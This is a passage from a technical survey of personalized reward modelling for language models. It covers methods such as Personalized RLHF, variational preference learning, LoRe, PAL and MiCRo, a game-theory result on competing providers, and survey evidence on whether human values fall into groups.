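Nobody proposes training a complete reward model from scratch for each person. Most methods keep one large model and add a small personal part. In Personalized RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set out in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, that part is a vector, meaning a list of numbers:

e_i = e_0 + o_i

Here e_0 is a generic vector that all users share, and o_i is user i's personal offset. The language model receives the user's vector as if it were ten extra words at the start of the prompt, along with any description the user has written of themselves. For an unknown user, the model receives only e_0.

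Training uses P-DPO, a personalized version of direct preference optimization. Ordinary DPO implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of how much more probable training has made it. P-DPO calculates this reward both for the person who made the comparison and for a generic user:

r_u(y) = β log [ π(y | x, u) / π_start(y | x) ]

loss = −α log σ(r_u(y₁) − r_u(y₂)) − (1 − α) log σ(r_0(y₁) − r_0(y₂))

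In these formulas, x is the prompt, y₁ is the response the person preferred, and y₂ is the one they rejected. π is the model in training, π_start is the starting model, and r_0 is the same reward with the generic user in place of u. The first term treats the comparison as this person's choice, and the second treats it as the generic user's, so that the generic vector learns what people have in common and works for new users. The weight α balances the two terms, and at α = 0 the first term drops out. Li, Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

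They first tested the method on ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, replacing the workers' real choices with simulated ones. In the simulation, seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing at all for the three. No summary in the training data was empty, so the model had extrapolated from the pattern to the correct optimum for someone who always prefers the shorter text. The result also shows that taking a narrow record of someone's choices literally can lead a model to write nothing for them.

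In a more realistic test, GPT-4o played 20 participants from PRISM, guided by their survey answers and feedback, and compared responses in 76 cases. It judged P-DPO at least as good as ordinary DPO in 49 of them. For a variant that builds each user's vector by mixing ten shared ones, the figure was 47, and with a hundred shared vectors it was 50. These differences are too small to favour individual vectors over shared ones. Ten of the 20 users were new to the model, so it had no personal vectors for them. Kirk and colleagues also tested P-DPO with real people and found a marginal gain.

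Personalized RLHF becomes a group-wise method if each user's vector must be exactly one of the K shared vectors. At the other extreme, a fully individual vector for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contains about 41,000 numbers (ten "words" of 4,096 numbers each), which is a lot to learn from the median PRISM user's 19 comparisons.

### Inferring the vector from a few comparisons

Personalized RLHF can learn a vector only for people whose comparisons were in the training data. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) remove this restriction by training a second network, the encoder, to work out a person's vector from a few of their comparisons. A new user answers two to eight questions, and the encoder produces their vector without further training.

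The encoder's output is a probability distribution over vectors, q(z | comparisons), with a mean and a spread. The method draws a vector z from this distribution and gives it to the reward model along with the response. It trains both networks together to maximize

E[ log σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) ] − KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

where A is the response the person preferred, B is the one they rejected, and p(z) is a fixed distribution that describes a user about whom nothing is known. The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's choices. The second is a penalty for moving away from p(z), so the encoder does so only as far as the person's answers justify. This is a form of partial pooling, which combines a person's own data with what other people's data suggest and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable.

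The spread shows how unsure the encoder is, so a developer can choose the questions whose answers would reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions chosen this way to match the performance of randomly chosen ones.

They also found that the rewards learned for different users had very different ranges, which disrupted the later training of the robot's policy. To fix this, they replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to others in the data. This is the Borda count again, calculated for one person instead of a population.

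For language models they measured accuracy on simulated users. These figures are for reward models based on GPT-2:

| Simulated users | Pooled model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two, who rank pets differently (disagreements only) | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two, judging by helpfulness or by honesty | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four, each judging by one criterion | 53.5% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama-2 7B, accuracy on the helpfulness-or-honesty task rose from 47.2% to 76.4%. The method still beat the pooled model when a quarter of a user's answers were wrong. When half were wrong, so that the answers carried no information, the two were equally accurate.

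These gains are large partly because Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed. Although the method is meant for individuals, they tested it on populations made up of two or four fixed types of user. In the helpfulness-or-honesty task, the encoder sorted the two types into separate clusters without anyone specifying the number of clusters in advance. This is an advantage over MaxMin-RLHF, but it doesn't show that the method can capture differences between people who belong to no type. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to simulate users because no suitable large dataset existed.

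The method can also fail without any obvious sign. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes cases of "posterior collapse", in which the reward model ignores the user's vector and becomes a pooled model. One cause is noisy feedback, which makes the vectors too unstable to be useful. Another is that the prompt and response are enough to predict most choices, so training does little to make the model use the vector. The proposed remedy starts by inverting all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences. A working encoder should give this user a vector that points the opposite way, and training can encourage this. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same remedy. It also measures how much more accurate its predictions are with each user's own vector than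 with a shuffled one. If there is no difference, the model has learned nothing specific to each user, even if its predictions are accurate.

### A conversation as the reward model

Both kinds of vector rely on people already knowing what they prefer. Blair and colleagues doubt that they do when the question is unfamiliar. Few people have a settled view on what counts as respect among computer-controlled farmers, and psychologists have long found that people form such preferences as they think about the question. Their system therefore talks to the person, then uses the transcript as the reward model.

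It begins by sorting recorded scenes into clusters and showing the person a typical one from each. The person says whether the behaviour is respectful and explains why. A language model (GPT-3.5) then suggests which features the person seems to be relying on, along with others they might consider, and the person responds. People who change their minds can revise their earlier answers.

The system next has the language model rate scenes that the person hasn't seen. It picks the scene with the highest uncertainty,

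U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

and asks the person about it. To score anything new, the language model reads the whole conversation together with the new scene and outputs whichever label is more probable. No training takes place, and anyone can read the transcript to see what the scores rest on.

Blair and colleagues tested this on the 21 participants who judged the farmers and on nine others who decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The baseline showed people examples and collected explanations but had no reflective dialogue.

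| Accuracy | Farmers (21 people) | Self-driving cars (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Best network per person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Best pooled network, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue thus added 9 and 12 percentage points to the baseline, though with nine people the second gain is only borderline significant. It needed four examples from each person in the farming study and six in the driving study. But participants agreed more in the driving study (0.460) than in the farming study (0.336), and in the driving study a pooled network with more labels beat the dialogue by 12 points. On the harder task of working from images of the dilemmas, the pooled network reached 77% and the individual networks averaged 67%. So even within the same laboratory, the better choice depended on how much people disagreed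 and how hard the preferences were to learn.

Some participants said the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. They labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, so part of the system's advantage may come from having influenced the labels it was later tested on predicting. If people form their preferences by reflecting, the method is meant to have this effect, but it also lets the language model influence what they end up wanting.

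### What current reward models miss about individuals

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well existing reward models pick the response that suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. Human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the second about 1.5. The gap was much smaller on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, where the first kind scored 4.9 to 5.0 and the second 4.3 to 4.7.

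Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best score in any subject, 75.9%, and most of the models scored between 60% and 75%. When Gemini also had the user's criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. The information needed to tell the two responses apart is therefore almost entirely in the criteria, and a model can apply those criteria when it has them.

In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so their score of 76% is weaker evidence that they can personalize than it appears. A model can reach that score by guessing what a typical person would want, which beats chance because individual wishes overlap with ordinary good advice. When Ma and colleagues added users' past questions, general reward models became less accurate. Accuracy improved when another model was trained to turn the history into a list of likely criteria first. This is consistent with Blair and colleagues'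 approach, in which the scoring model also works from a person's reasons in words.

Averaged over this benchmark's three subjects, variational preference learning beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry model by about 5 points when both used an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and lost by about 15 when both used a smaller one. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt the method to work without the earlier comparisons its encoder normally uses.

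### When competition favours personal models

So far we have assumed that the developer is trying to serve its users. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when it isn't. For example, a drug manufacturer might offer a medical assistant because it wants doctors to prescribe its products. They describe a game in which several providers each commit to a rule for how their model will converse. Each user then picks a provider, talks to its model and makes a decision. In the personalized version, a provider can set a different rule for each user. In the anonymous version, it must use the same rule for everyone, as with a model that anyone can download.

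Their main assumption, Weak Market Alignment, has two parts. What provider j gains must be a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's decision:

provider j's gain = Σ_i λ_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + constant

Here a_i is user i's decision, y is the true state of the world, F_ji measures how much provider j likes that decision, and λ_ji is how much weight the provider puts on that user. Each user's own interests must also be a combination of the same amounts, with no negative weights:

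user i's gain = Σ_j w_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + constant

No single provider has to be aligned with the user, as long as the providers' biases, suitably weighted, add up to what the user wants.

Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the personalized game, each user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that knows only what these providers all know. (If the condition holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.) Suppose a user did worse than she would with that aligned provider. Any of the actual providers could then offer her the ideal rule, and she would switch to it. Other users would be unaffected, so the provider's gains from them would stay the same. No provider can profit from such a change in equilibrium, so her switch can't raise any F_ji for her. Her own gain is a weighted sum of those amounts,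 so it can't rise either, which contradicts the assumption that the ideal rule would be better for her.

The argument fails when everyone gets the same rule. Suppose two providers know which of 1,000 options is right, and two users don't. A user gains 1 by choosing the right option and 0.01 by not choosing, so a user without information won't choose. Provider 1 gains ⅓ if user 1 chooses correctly and ⅔ if user 2 doesn't choose. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If a provider has to tell both users or neither, it gains ⅓ by revealing the answer and ⅔ by staying silent, so both providers stay silent and each user gets 0.01. With personal rules, provider 1 tells user 1, provider 2 tells user 2, and both users get 1. Each provider now gets only ⅓, but neither can do better by going back to silence. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older economics result in which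 firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete away their profits.

Anonymous models can also serve everyone, but only under stronger conditions. Each provider's gain must be a positive combination of the users' gains, and a single rule, such as telling users everything, must be best for all of them. Otherwise, the model can use the first round of conversation to ask who the user is, which brings personalization back. The personalized guarantee would still hold if a new user arrived, whatever their preferences, while the anonymous one might not.

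The theorem assumes that users know how each model will behave towards them, choose the best one and can switch freely. Real users may not notice that a model is steering them, and a provider that has learned someone's preferences over several years is hard to leave. The result also doesn't require users to be individuals. If the members of a group want the same things and know the same things, one rule per group works just as well. In Collina and colleagues' test with survey data, the "users" were demographic groups and the providers were language models. Combinations of models matched the groups' answers better than any single model, and the match improved as more models were added. But the test measured average errors, and the theorem needs a bound on the worst case.

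### Cost and validation

The usual objection to personal models is that a billion of them would be too expensive. Gârbacea replies that the personal part of each model can be very small. She cites S-LoRA, which serves thousands of small add-ons to one language model from a single graphics processor. A Personalized RLHF vector of 41,000 numbers takes up about 80 kilobytes, so a billion of them would need about 80 terabytes, a modest amount for a large AI company. The reply works less well for verbal reward models, because each score requires a language model to read a whole conversation. Blair and colleagues accept that this can be prohibitively expensive in large-scale training. They suggest having the language model write a short program to do the scoring instead, though this is less flexible.

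Another objection is that each person supplies too little data. Gârbacea calls this a design problem and points to methods that need only a few examples or use carefully chosen questions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, for instance, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) infer a person's rewards from ten responses by assuming that everyone's tastes combine the same few components. Human judges preferred the results to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time.

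The objection about validation, which Kim and colleagues raised for exoskeletons, is harder to meet. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", in which developers keep accuracy, safety and the treatment of third parties the same for all users but let tone, length, format and technical level adapt freely. On value-laden and sensitive topics, a model may adapt only if users can see and correct what it has inferred about them. An auditor would then check that the limits hold, including by trying to break them, and wouldn't have to examine every variant.

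This is convincing for tone and length, where a mistake does little harm. It is less convincing for value-laden topics, where the case for pluralistic alignment is strongest and where Gârbacea asks for the most safeguards. She also wants preference models that people can inspect instead of "black-box user embeddings". People can inspect a transcript or a written list of criteria, but not the vectors in Personalized RLHF and variational preference learning, which are the methods that best address the objection about cost.

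## Shared components with personal weights

The compromise between group-wise and per-user models is to share the reward components and vary only their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the weights by group, and Shenfeld and colleagues by person. The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict what someone will think of a film they haven't seen by assuming that everyone's tastes combine the same few factors in different proportions.

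Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write a person's reward as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

This has the same form as the formula of Mukherjee and colleagues, with a person u in place of a group. Here e(x, y) is a frozen model's description of prompt x and response y, a list of 4,096 numbers in the experiments. Each of the K columns of V turns that list into a score for one component. The ᵀ turns the list on its side for the multiplication. Each person has their own list w_u of K nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so the reward is a weighted average of the K scores.

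Training fits V and everyone's weights together, using the usual Bradley–Terry penalty. It averages the penalty within each person first, so that people who made many comparisons don't dominate. For a new person, the developer keeps V fixed and fits only the weights. With ten components, there are nine free numbers to fit, compared with about 41,000 in a Personalized RLHF vector.

### Two components, three people

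Suppose there are two components, detail and plain language, and three answers to a question about inflation. Ana cares only about detail, Ben only about plain language, and Chloe equally about both. The table gives each answer's component scores and its reward for each person.

| Answer | Detail | Plain language | Ana (1, 0) | Ben (0, 1) | Chloe (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, technical | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
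| B: short, simple | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C: fairly full, fairly simple | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ana likes A best, Ben likes B and Chloe likes C. If the developer had one reward model for people like Ana and another for people like Ben, Chloe would never get C, because both models rank it second.

Ana and Ben each have all their weight on a single component, so each belongs to a group of people with the same reward function. If everyone is like them, LoRe is a group-wise model with K groups, but if weights can fall anywhere, it describes a continuum of reward functions. With K = 1 it is a pooled model, and with as many components as people, everyone can have their own reward function. The dispute between group-wise and per-user models is therefore partly about where people's weights lie.

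People's preferences among the answers to a single prompt can't settle that question. If w is a person's weight on detail, A scores 3w, B scores 3(1 − w) and C always scores 2. People with w above ⅔ prefer A, those with w below ⅓ prefer B, and everyone else prefers C, so an even spread of weights would look like three equal groups. A prompt whose answers had different scores would divide the same people at different weights.

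Bose and colleagues simulated populations along this range, using ten existing reward models as the components. At one extreme, nearly every simulated user followed a single component. At the other, which they call "near uniform", a typical user still leaned on one or two components. The expected sum of a user's squared weights there is 0.55, where 1 means all the weight is on one component and 0.1 means the weights are equal. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about people with mixed tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a data-preparation bug that also makes LoRe's published accuracies unreliable.

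LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so someone who dislikes detail can't give it a weight of −1. LoRe needs another component that rewards brevity. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one component can serve both people who like detail and people who dislike it. But the components, which are the columns of V, then lose any fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix R, we can replace V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u without changing any predictions.

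### PAL: ideal points and prototypes

In LoRe, if a person likes detail, more detail is always better. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead builds on the ideal-point model, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers responses closer to it. This allows for someone who wants an answer of about 200 words and dislikes both shorter and longer ones.

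PAL builds these points from K prototypes, p₁ to p_K, which it learns from everyone's data:

a_u = w_u1 p₁ + … + w_uK p_K

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

Here a_u is the person's ideal point, and the weights again can't be negative and must add up to 1. The shared network f places responses in a space where the distance between two responses is meant to reflect how different they seem to people. With three prototypes, every ideal point lies in the triangle they form. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will fail for a new user whose ideal point falls outside it. In a second version of PAL, the prototypes depend on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their own model.

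Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the simulated preferences for long or short Reddit summaries that Li, Zhou and colleagues had used. For people in the training data, PAL was 92.8% accurate and Personalized RLHF was 91.1%. For new people, PAL was 91.6% accurate and Personalized RLHF about 55%. But PAL had been given ten comparisons from each new person, while Personalized RLHF treated them all as one generic user. Chen and colleagues say that PAL has 100 times fewer parameters than Personalized RLHF. They also say that it has 6.3 billion fewer, and since its base model has 350 million, that suggests a factor nearer 20.

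On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images, PAL scored 70.5% and the best earlier model scored 68.0%. PAL has 6.3 million trainable parameters, 156 times fewer than that model. But PAL could beat the earlier model even with a single prototype, which gives everybody the same ideal point, so personalization can't explain the gain. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators had made the data uniform. When they tinted the images and simulated one group that liked red and another that liked blue, PAL scored 95.2% and a pooled model scored 75.4%.

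They also prove that, when f is linear, sharing reduces the data each person must supply. If D is the length of a response's description, the number of comparisons needed per person grows with K instead of D once there are on the order of D² people. For a description of 1,000 numbers, that is about a million people. Bounds like this are usually pessimistic, but the reduction for each person does depend on having many other people.

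### Borrowing from similar people

Fitting each person's weights separately leaves some of the information in other people's choices unused, and it gives a single estimate with no measure of its reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a distribution for each person, as variational preference learning does. Each comparison gives a rough location for the person's tastes, with a spread, and the method averages these locations, counting those with less spread more heavily. It then sets the person's weights according to how close the result is to each shared component. In the paper's tests, the method was more accurate than LoRe and PAL on three datasets.

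Their training formula also moves a prediction towards 50% when the components give different reward gaps. Chloe's overall reward gap between C and A is 0.5, which normally means a 62% chance of choosing C. But C scores 2 higher on plain language and A scores 1 higher on detail, so the formula lowers the chance to about 59%. This adjustment makes sense if we don't know which component Chloe cares about. But she may be quite sure that she cares about both, and the formula makes the same adjustment whether her tastes are mixed or our estimate of them is uncertain.

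*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses similarities between people more directly. It builds a graph with one kind of link between each person and the responses they chose, and another kind between each person and the responses they rejected. A neural network then repeatedly updates each person's vector from the responses they judged, and each response's vector from the people who judged it. If Ana and Ben chose the same response, and Ben and Chloe chose another, Chloe's answers can help predict Ana's even though Ana and Chloe never judged the same response. Nobody has to define groups. A new person's vector is a weighted average of the vectors of people who chose some of the same responses. The people whose predicted preferences best match the new person's answers get the most weight.

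In a test with 10,000 simulated users of four types, who gave 16 comparisons each, CoPL was 62.6% accurate and a pooled model was 56.2%. A benchmark model given everyone's type and all the annotations reached 61.5%, so CoPL achieved practically all of the possible gain. However, each user belonged to exactly one type, and all the comparisons came from a common set of about 26,000, so about six users judged each one. PRISM's prompts aren't shared, which would leave the graph with almost no links between people, so Community Alignment suits the method much better.

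### Weights that change with the question

The same person may want detail about tax and brevity about recipes, and a fixed w_u can't represent that. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the weights depend on the prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))

A small router network computes the weights f_k(x) from the prompt x, and r_k is the k-th reward component. The formula averages the components' probabilities, whereas LoRe averages their rewards. MiCRo learns the components from ordinary comparisons, without information about who made them.

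In a second stage, the developer supplies context, such as a statement that the user values scientific rigour, and about 50 example comparisons for each criterion. After each comparison, MiCRo raises the weights of the components that predicted the choice well. In the simplest setting, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the component gave to the actual choice, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two components start with equal weights and give that choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their new weights are ⅔ and ⅓. The router then learns to produce these weights from the prompt and context, so it can handle new prompts and contexts.

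On a dataset whose comparisons come with explicit criteria, MiCRo reached 82.2% accuracy, against 65.9% for a single reward model and 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights. On another dataset it beat the single model by only two points. When Shen and colleagues instead learned the components from a large general dataset and tested on the first dataset, the advantage was one point. They acknowledge that the contexts were explicit and partly synthetic, whereas real users often don't say what they want. The experiments show that a model can follow a stated criterion, which is easier than inferring what a particular person wants when they haven't stated it.

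Each component in a model like MiCRo may not represent a distinct kind of taste. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) examined what these components, which they call experts, had learned. With ordinary training, the router gave every expert nearly equal weight on every prompt, and the experts' scores were strongly correlated. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and added three penalties. One makes the router use few experts per prompt, another makes it use all the experts about equally across prompts, and the third discourages similar outputs from different experts.

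They trained these "sparse" experts on Reddit posts in four subject areas without telling the model which area each post came from. On average, 84.8% of the prompts most strongly assigned to an expert came from that expert's main area, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. Accuracy on general preferences fell by one to three points. The sparse experts were easier to recombine for a new criterion. Adjusting only the router on 50 examples raised their accuracy by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while ordinary experts gained 9.6 points.

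The gain was much smaller for simulated individuals, at 2.5 points, although ordinary experts lost accuracy on them. The gain may be smaller partly because the sparse experts specialize in types of request. Their descriptions include "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" and requests for help with illegal or harmful activities. This division is sensible, but two people who send the same request can still want different answers.

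### Matching the shares without knowing who answered

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give up on finding anyone's weights. They look for a small set of reward functions, with a weight α_j for each, such that the share of functions preferring a response matches the share of people who do. The predicted share for a pair of responses is

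p̂(x, A, B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share, the set is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε. For a 60/40 split, two functions with opposite verdicts and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match exactly.

The method needs several judgements of each pair to estimate p*, but it doesn't need to know who made them or which groups those people belong to. It therefore can't recover the true groups, and it isn't designed to. Li, Wang and colleagues constructed two populations with different groups but identical shares on every pair, and either would be an equally good answer here.

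A small set of reward functions is enough, however large the population. If we draw k people at random and use their reward functions, the expected squared error for a pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, where p* is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so twenty-five functions bring the error down to at most 0.01, a typical gap of ten percentage points. In practice, nobody can see people's reward functions, and Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and known shares. No efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. They instead add functions one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones.

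On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the shares better than the best possible single function. This measure puts the single function at a disadvantage because it counts it as predicting 100% or 0% for every pair, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%. The comparison is fairer when applied to a language model later trained to maximize one reward, since that model gives everybody the same answer.

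How much people gain depends on how the developer uses the set of reward functions. The developer can train a separate language model on each function, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to the weights. In the 60/40 case, random picking gives people the answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% from always giving A. Random picking varies the answers across the population, but individuals benefit only if they can choose. A set calibrated on pairs of responses may also give the wrong share of first choices among three or more.

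### How varied the users must be

All the methods that give new people weights on existing components assume that those components can be learned from earlier users' data. Suppose everyone in the training data is like Chloe, who gives detail and plain language weights of ½ each. If the model scores an answer one point too high on detail and one point too low on plain language, the errors cancel in every reward, and no amount of data from these users can reveal them. The errors don't cancel for Ana, whose weights are unequal, so the model misjudges the answer for her.

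*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) gives a formal condition for learning the components efficiently. Users' weight vectors must together cover every direction in which an error could change somebody's best response. This is guaranteed if the average of w_u w_uᵀ over users has full rank, which means that the weight vectors span the whole space. Ana and Ben together meet this test, but a group of users who all share Chloe's weights would fail it, however large the group.

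Kang measures success by regret, the reward a person loses when the model's top-ranked response isn't their true favourite, added up over all rounds of feedback. If the user diversity condition holds, a simple learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If it fails, then by the theorem, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner in a broad class. Kang therefore calls user diversity necessary and sufficient.

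The case that the condition is necessary looks weaker than this suggests. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is closed and bounded and that every user's favourite response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Under these assumptions, an error too small to show in anyone's choices is also too small to change anyone's favourite, so it is hard to see how the condition could fail. Kang's result for data collected in advance gets its fast learning rate from the same assumptions, without a diversity condition. The theorem also covers a fixed set of users, while the user at risk in the example is new.

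The supporting evidence is a simulation with ten users and ten components, in which most of the regret accumulated early and then nearly stopped growing. The simulation ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user, roughly 2,000 times as many as the median PRISM participant gave.

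## Whether people's values fall into groups: evidence from surveys

The same shared components can describe a few separate types of people or a continuous spread, depending on whether people's weights cluster. Social scientists have long studied a similar question about human values, with far larger samples than PRISM or Community Alignment. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked people what matters to them in life, and preferences among AI responses may follow a different pattern.

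Much of the research compares countries, which are easy groups to record. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that each measure values differently:

| Dataset | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples, Europe | 19 | 42,359 |
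| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between countries. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence ranked high everywhere, and people largely agreed about them. Only conformity varied in a way that would make it a good measure of national culture. They also ruled out that the similarity arose because people judge themselves against their compatriots, which would hide real differences between countries, or because people in different countries use rating scales differently.

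This weakens the argument that each country should have its own reward model because its people share distinctive values. But two people who both value freedom and security can still disagree about which matters more when the two conflict. Similarly, nearly everyone in PRISM wanted AI to be factual, but people disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values.

Other researchers have described countries as much more distinct. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel wrote in 2010 that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, reply that this is not true of Europe, at least for the values in Schwartz's questionnaire. National averages there differ by much less than two within-country standard deviations. They also discuss Michael Minkov and Geert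 Hofstede, who grouped regions by their average values, found that regions of the same country often ended up together, and took this as evidence that national cultures are homogeneous.

Regions can cluster by country even if individuals hardly do, because averaging removes most individual differences. Suppose country accounts for 15% of the variance between people, and the other 85% is between people in the same country. If we average 500 people in each region, the within-country variance shrinks from 85 to 85/500, or 0.17, while the between-country variance stays at 15. Country then accounts for about 99% of the variance between regional averages. A reward model has to predict individuals' values, so the 15% is the figure that matters for it.

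That figure is realistic. *Differences in work values* (2014) analyses individual answers to questions about work based on Hofstede's framework, and estimates that about 85% of the variation lies within countries. It also describes an objection to all such estimates. Random errors, such as a misread question or a careless tick, add to the variance within countries but not between them, so they make the within-country share look larger than it is.

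If 40 of the 85 points of variance within countries were error, the true variance would be 60 points, and country would account for 15 of them, or 25%. For country to account for half, 70 of the 85 points would have to be error. Correcting for error could therefore raise the country share substantially, but most of the variation would remain within countries unless the answers were extremely unreliable. Some errors instead inflate the country share, such as a translation that makes one country's respondents score higher on a question.

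### How much two groups overlap

*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) measured how much the answers of two groups overlap, which is easier to picture than a share of variance. It used World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries and compared groups by gender, age, education, income, country and religion on 22 variables, including values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was above 90%.

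Their measure starts from Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The same assumption lets us calculate how much of the variance the group explains and how often one answer would let us guess a person's group correctly, if the groups are equally large:

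| Gap between averages (d) | Overlap | Variance explained by group | Correct guesses from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ("small") | 92% | 1% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 2% | 56% |
| 0.5 ("medium") | 80% | 6% | 60% |
| 0.8 ("large") | 69% | 14% | 66% |
| 1.6 | 42% | 39% | 79% |

Even when psychologists call the difference between two groups large, the groups' distributions mostly overlap. Yemenis, for example, trust science more than Americans do (d = 0.51), but the two distributions overlap by 80%. The last row shows the biggest gap between any two countries on that question, between India and Libya. The median answer was 6.33 out of 10 in India and 9.67 in Libya. Hanel and colleagues point out that both medians are on the trusting side of the scale.

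Countries were the least similar of the groupings, according to Science Trends' *People from different countries, age groups and with different formal education level*. ecnmy's account of the research, *We're all more similar than we think*, gives average overlaps of 80% for nationality, 91% for religion and 95% for gender, but wrongly takes the last figure to mean that men and women agree 95% of the time. If half of all men and half of all women favour a policy, the overlap is 100%, yet a man and a woman picked at random agree only half the time. Two groups with a high overlap contain a similar mix of views, but the people in them may still disagree with one another, so a pooled reward model could serve many of them badly.

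These questions were also abstract. People who agree that creativity or freedom matters might mean different things by it, which would affect which AI responses they prefer. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, tested this by asking people in Brazil, India and the UK for examples of what the values meant to them. He found some differences between countries. For example, people in Britain especially tended to associate creativity with art and not with science, although this seemed to depend on how he presented the two. Overall, the examples varied more within countries than between them, so asking about concrete matters did not reveal separate national groups.

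### Small differences that add up

People can fall into groups even when differences between the groups account for little of the variance in their answers. Suppose two equally large groups answer 100 questions, and the first group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher on every one. Suppose also that, within each group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their other answers. Group membership then explains only about 2% of the variance on any question, as the table shows.

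But the gaps add up faster than the individual variation does. Over 100 questions, the difference between the groups' average totals is 100 × 0.3 = 30. The standard deviation of the totals within each group is only √100 = 10, because a person's high answers partly cancel their low ones. The groups' average totals are therefore three standard deviations apart, and the totals form two clear humps. If we assign everyone to the group with the nearer average, we classify Φ(1.5), or about 93%, of people correctly.

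These groups are real and easy to detect, but knowing a person's group doesn't help much in predicting any single answer. We can correctly predict which side of the midpoint they take on a question only 56% of the time. Two members of the same group take the same side on about 51 of the 100 questions, versus about 49 for members of different groups. The silhouette score for these groups would be about 0.02, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for PREC's groups of simulated robot users.

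How much group-wise reward models would help these people depends on how many questions the two responses differ on. If they differ on only one, such as how formal to be, a group's model can do little better than guess. When responses differ on all 100 questions, as two party manifestos might, people's preferences depend on something like the total across questions, and a person's group predicts 93% of choices. Most pairs of chatbot answers probably fall somewhere in between.

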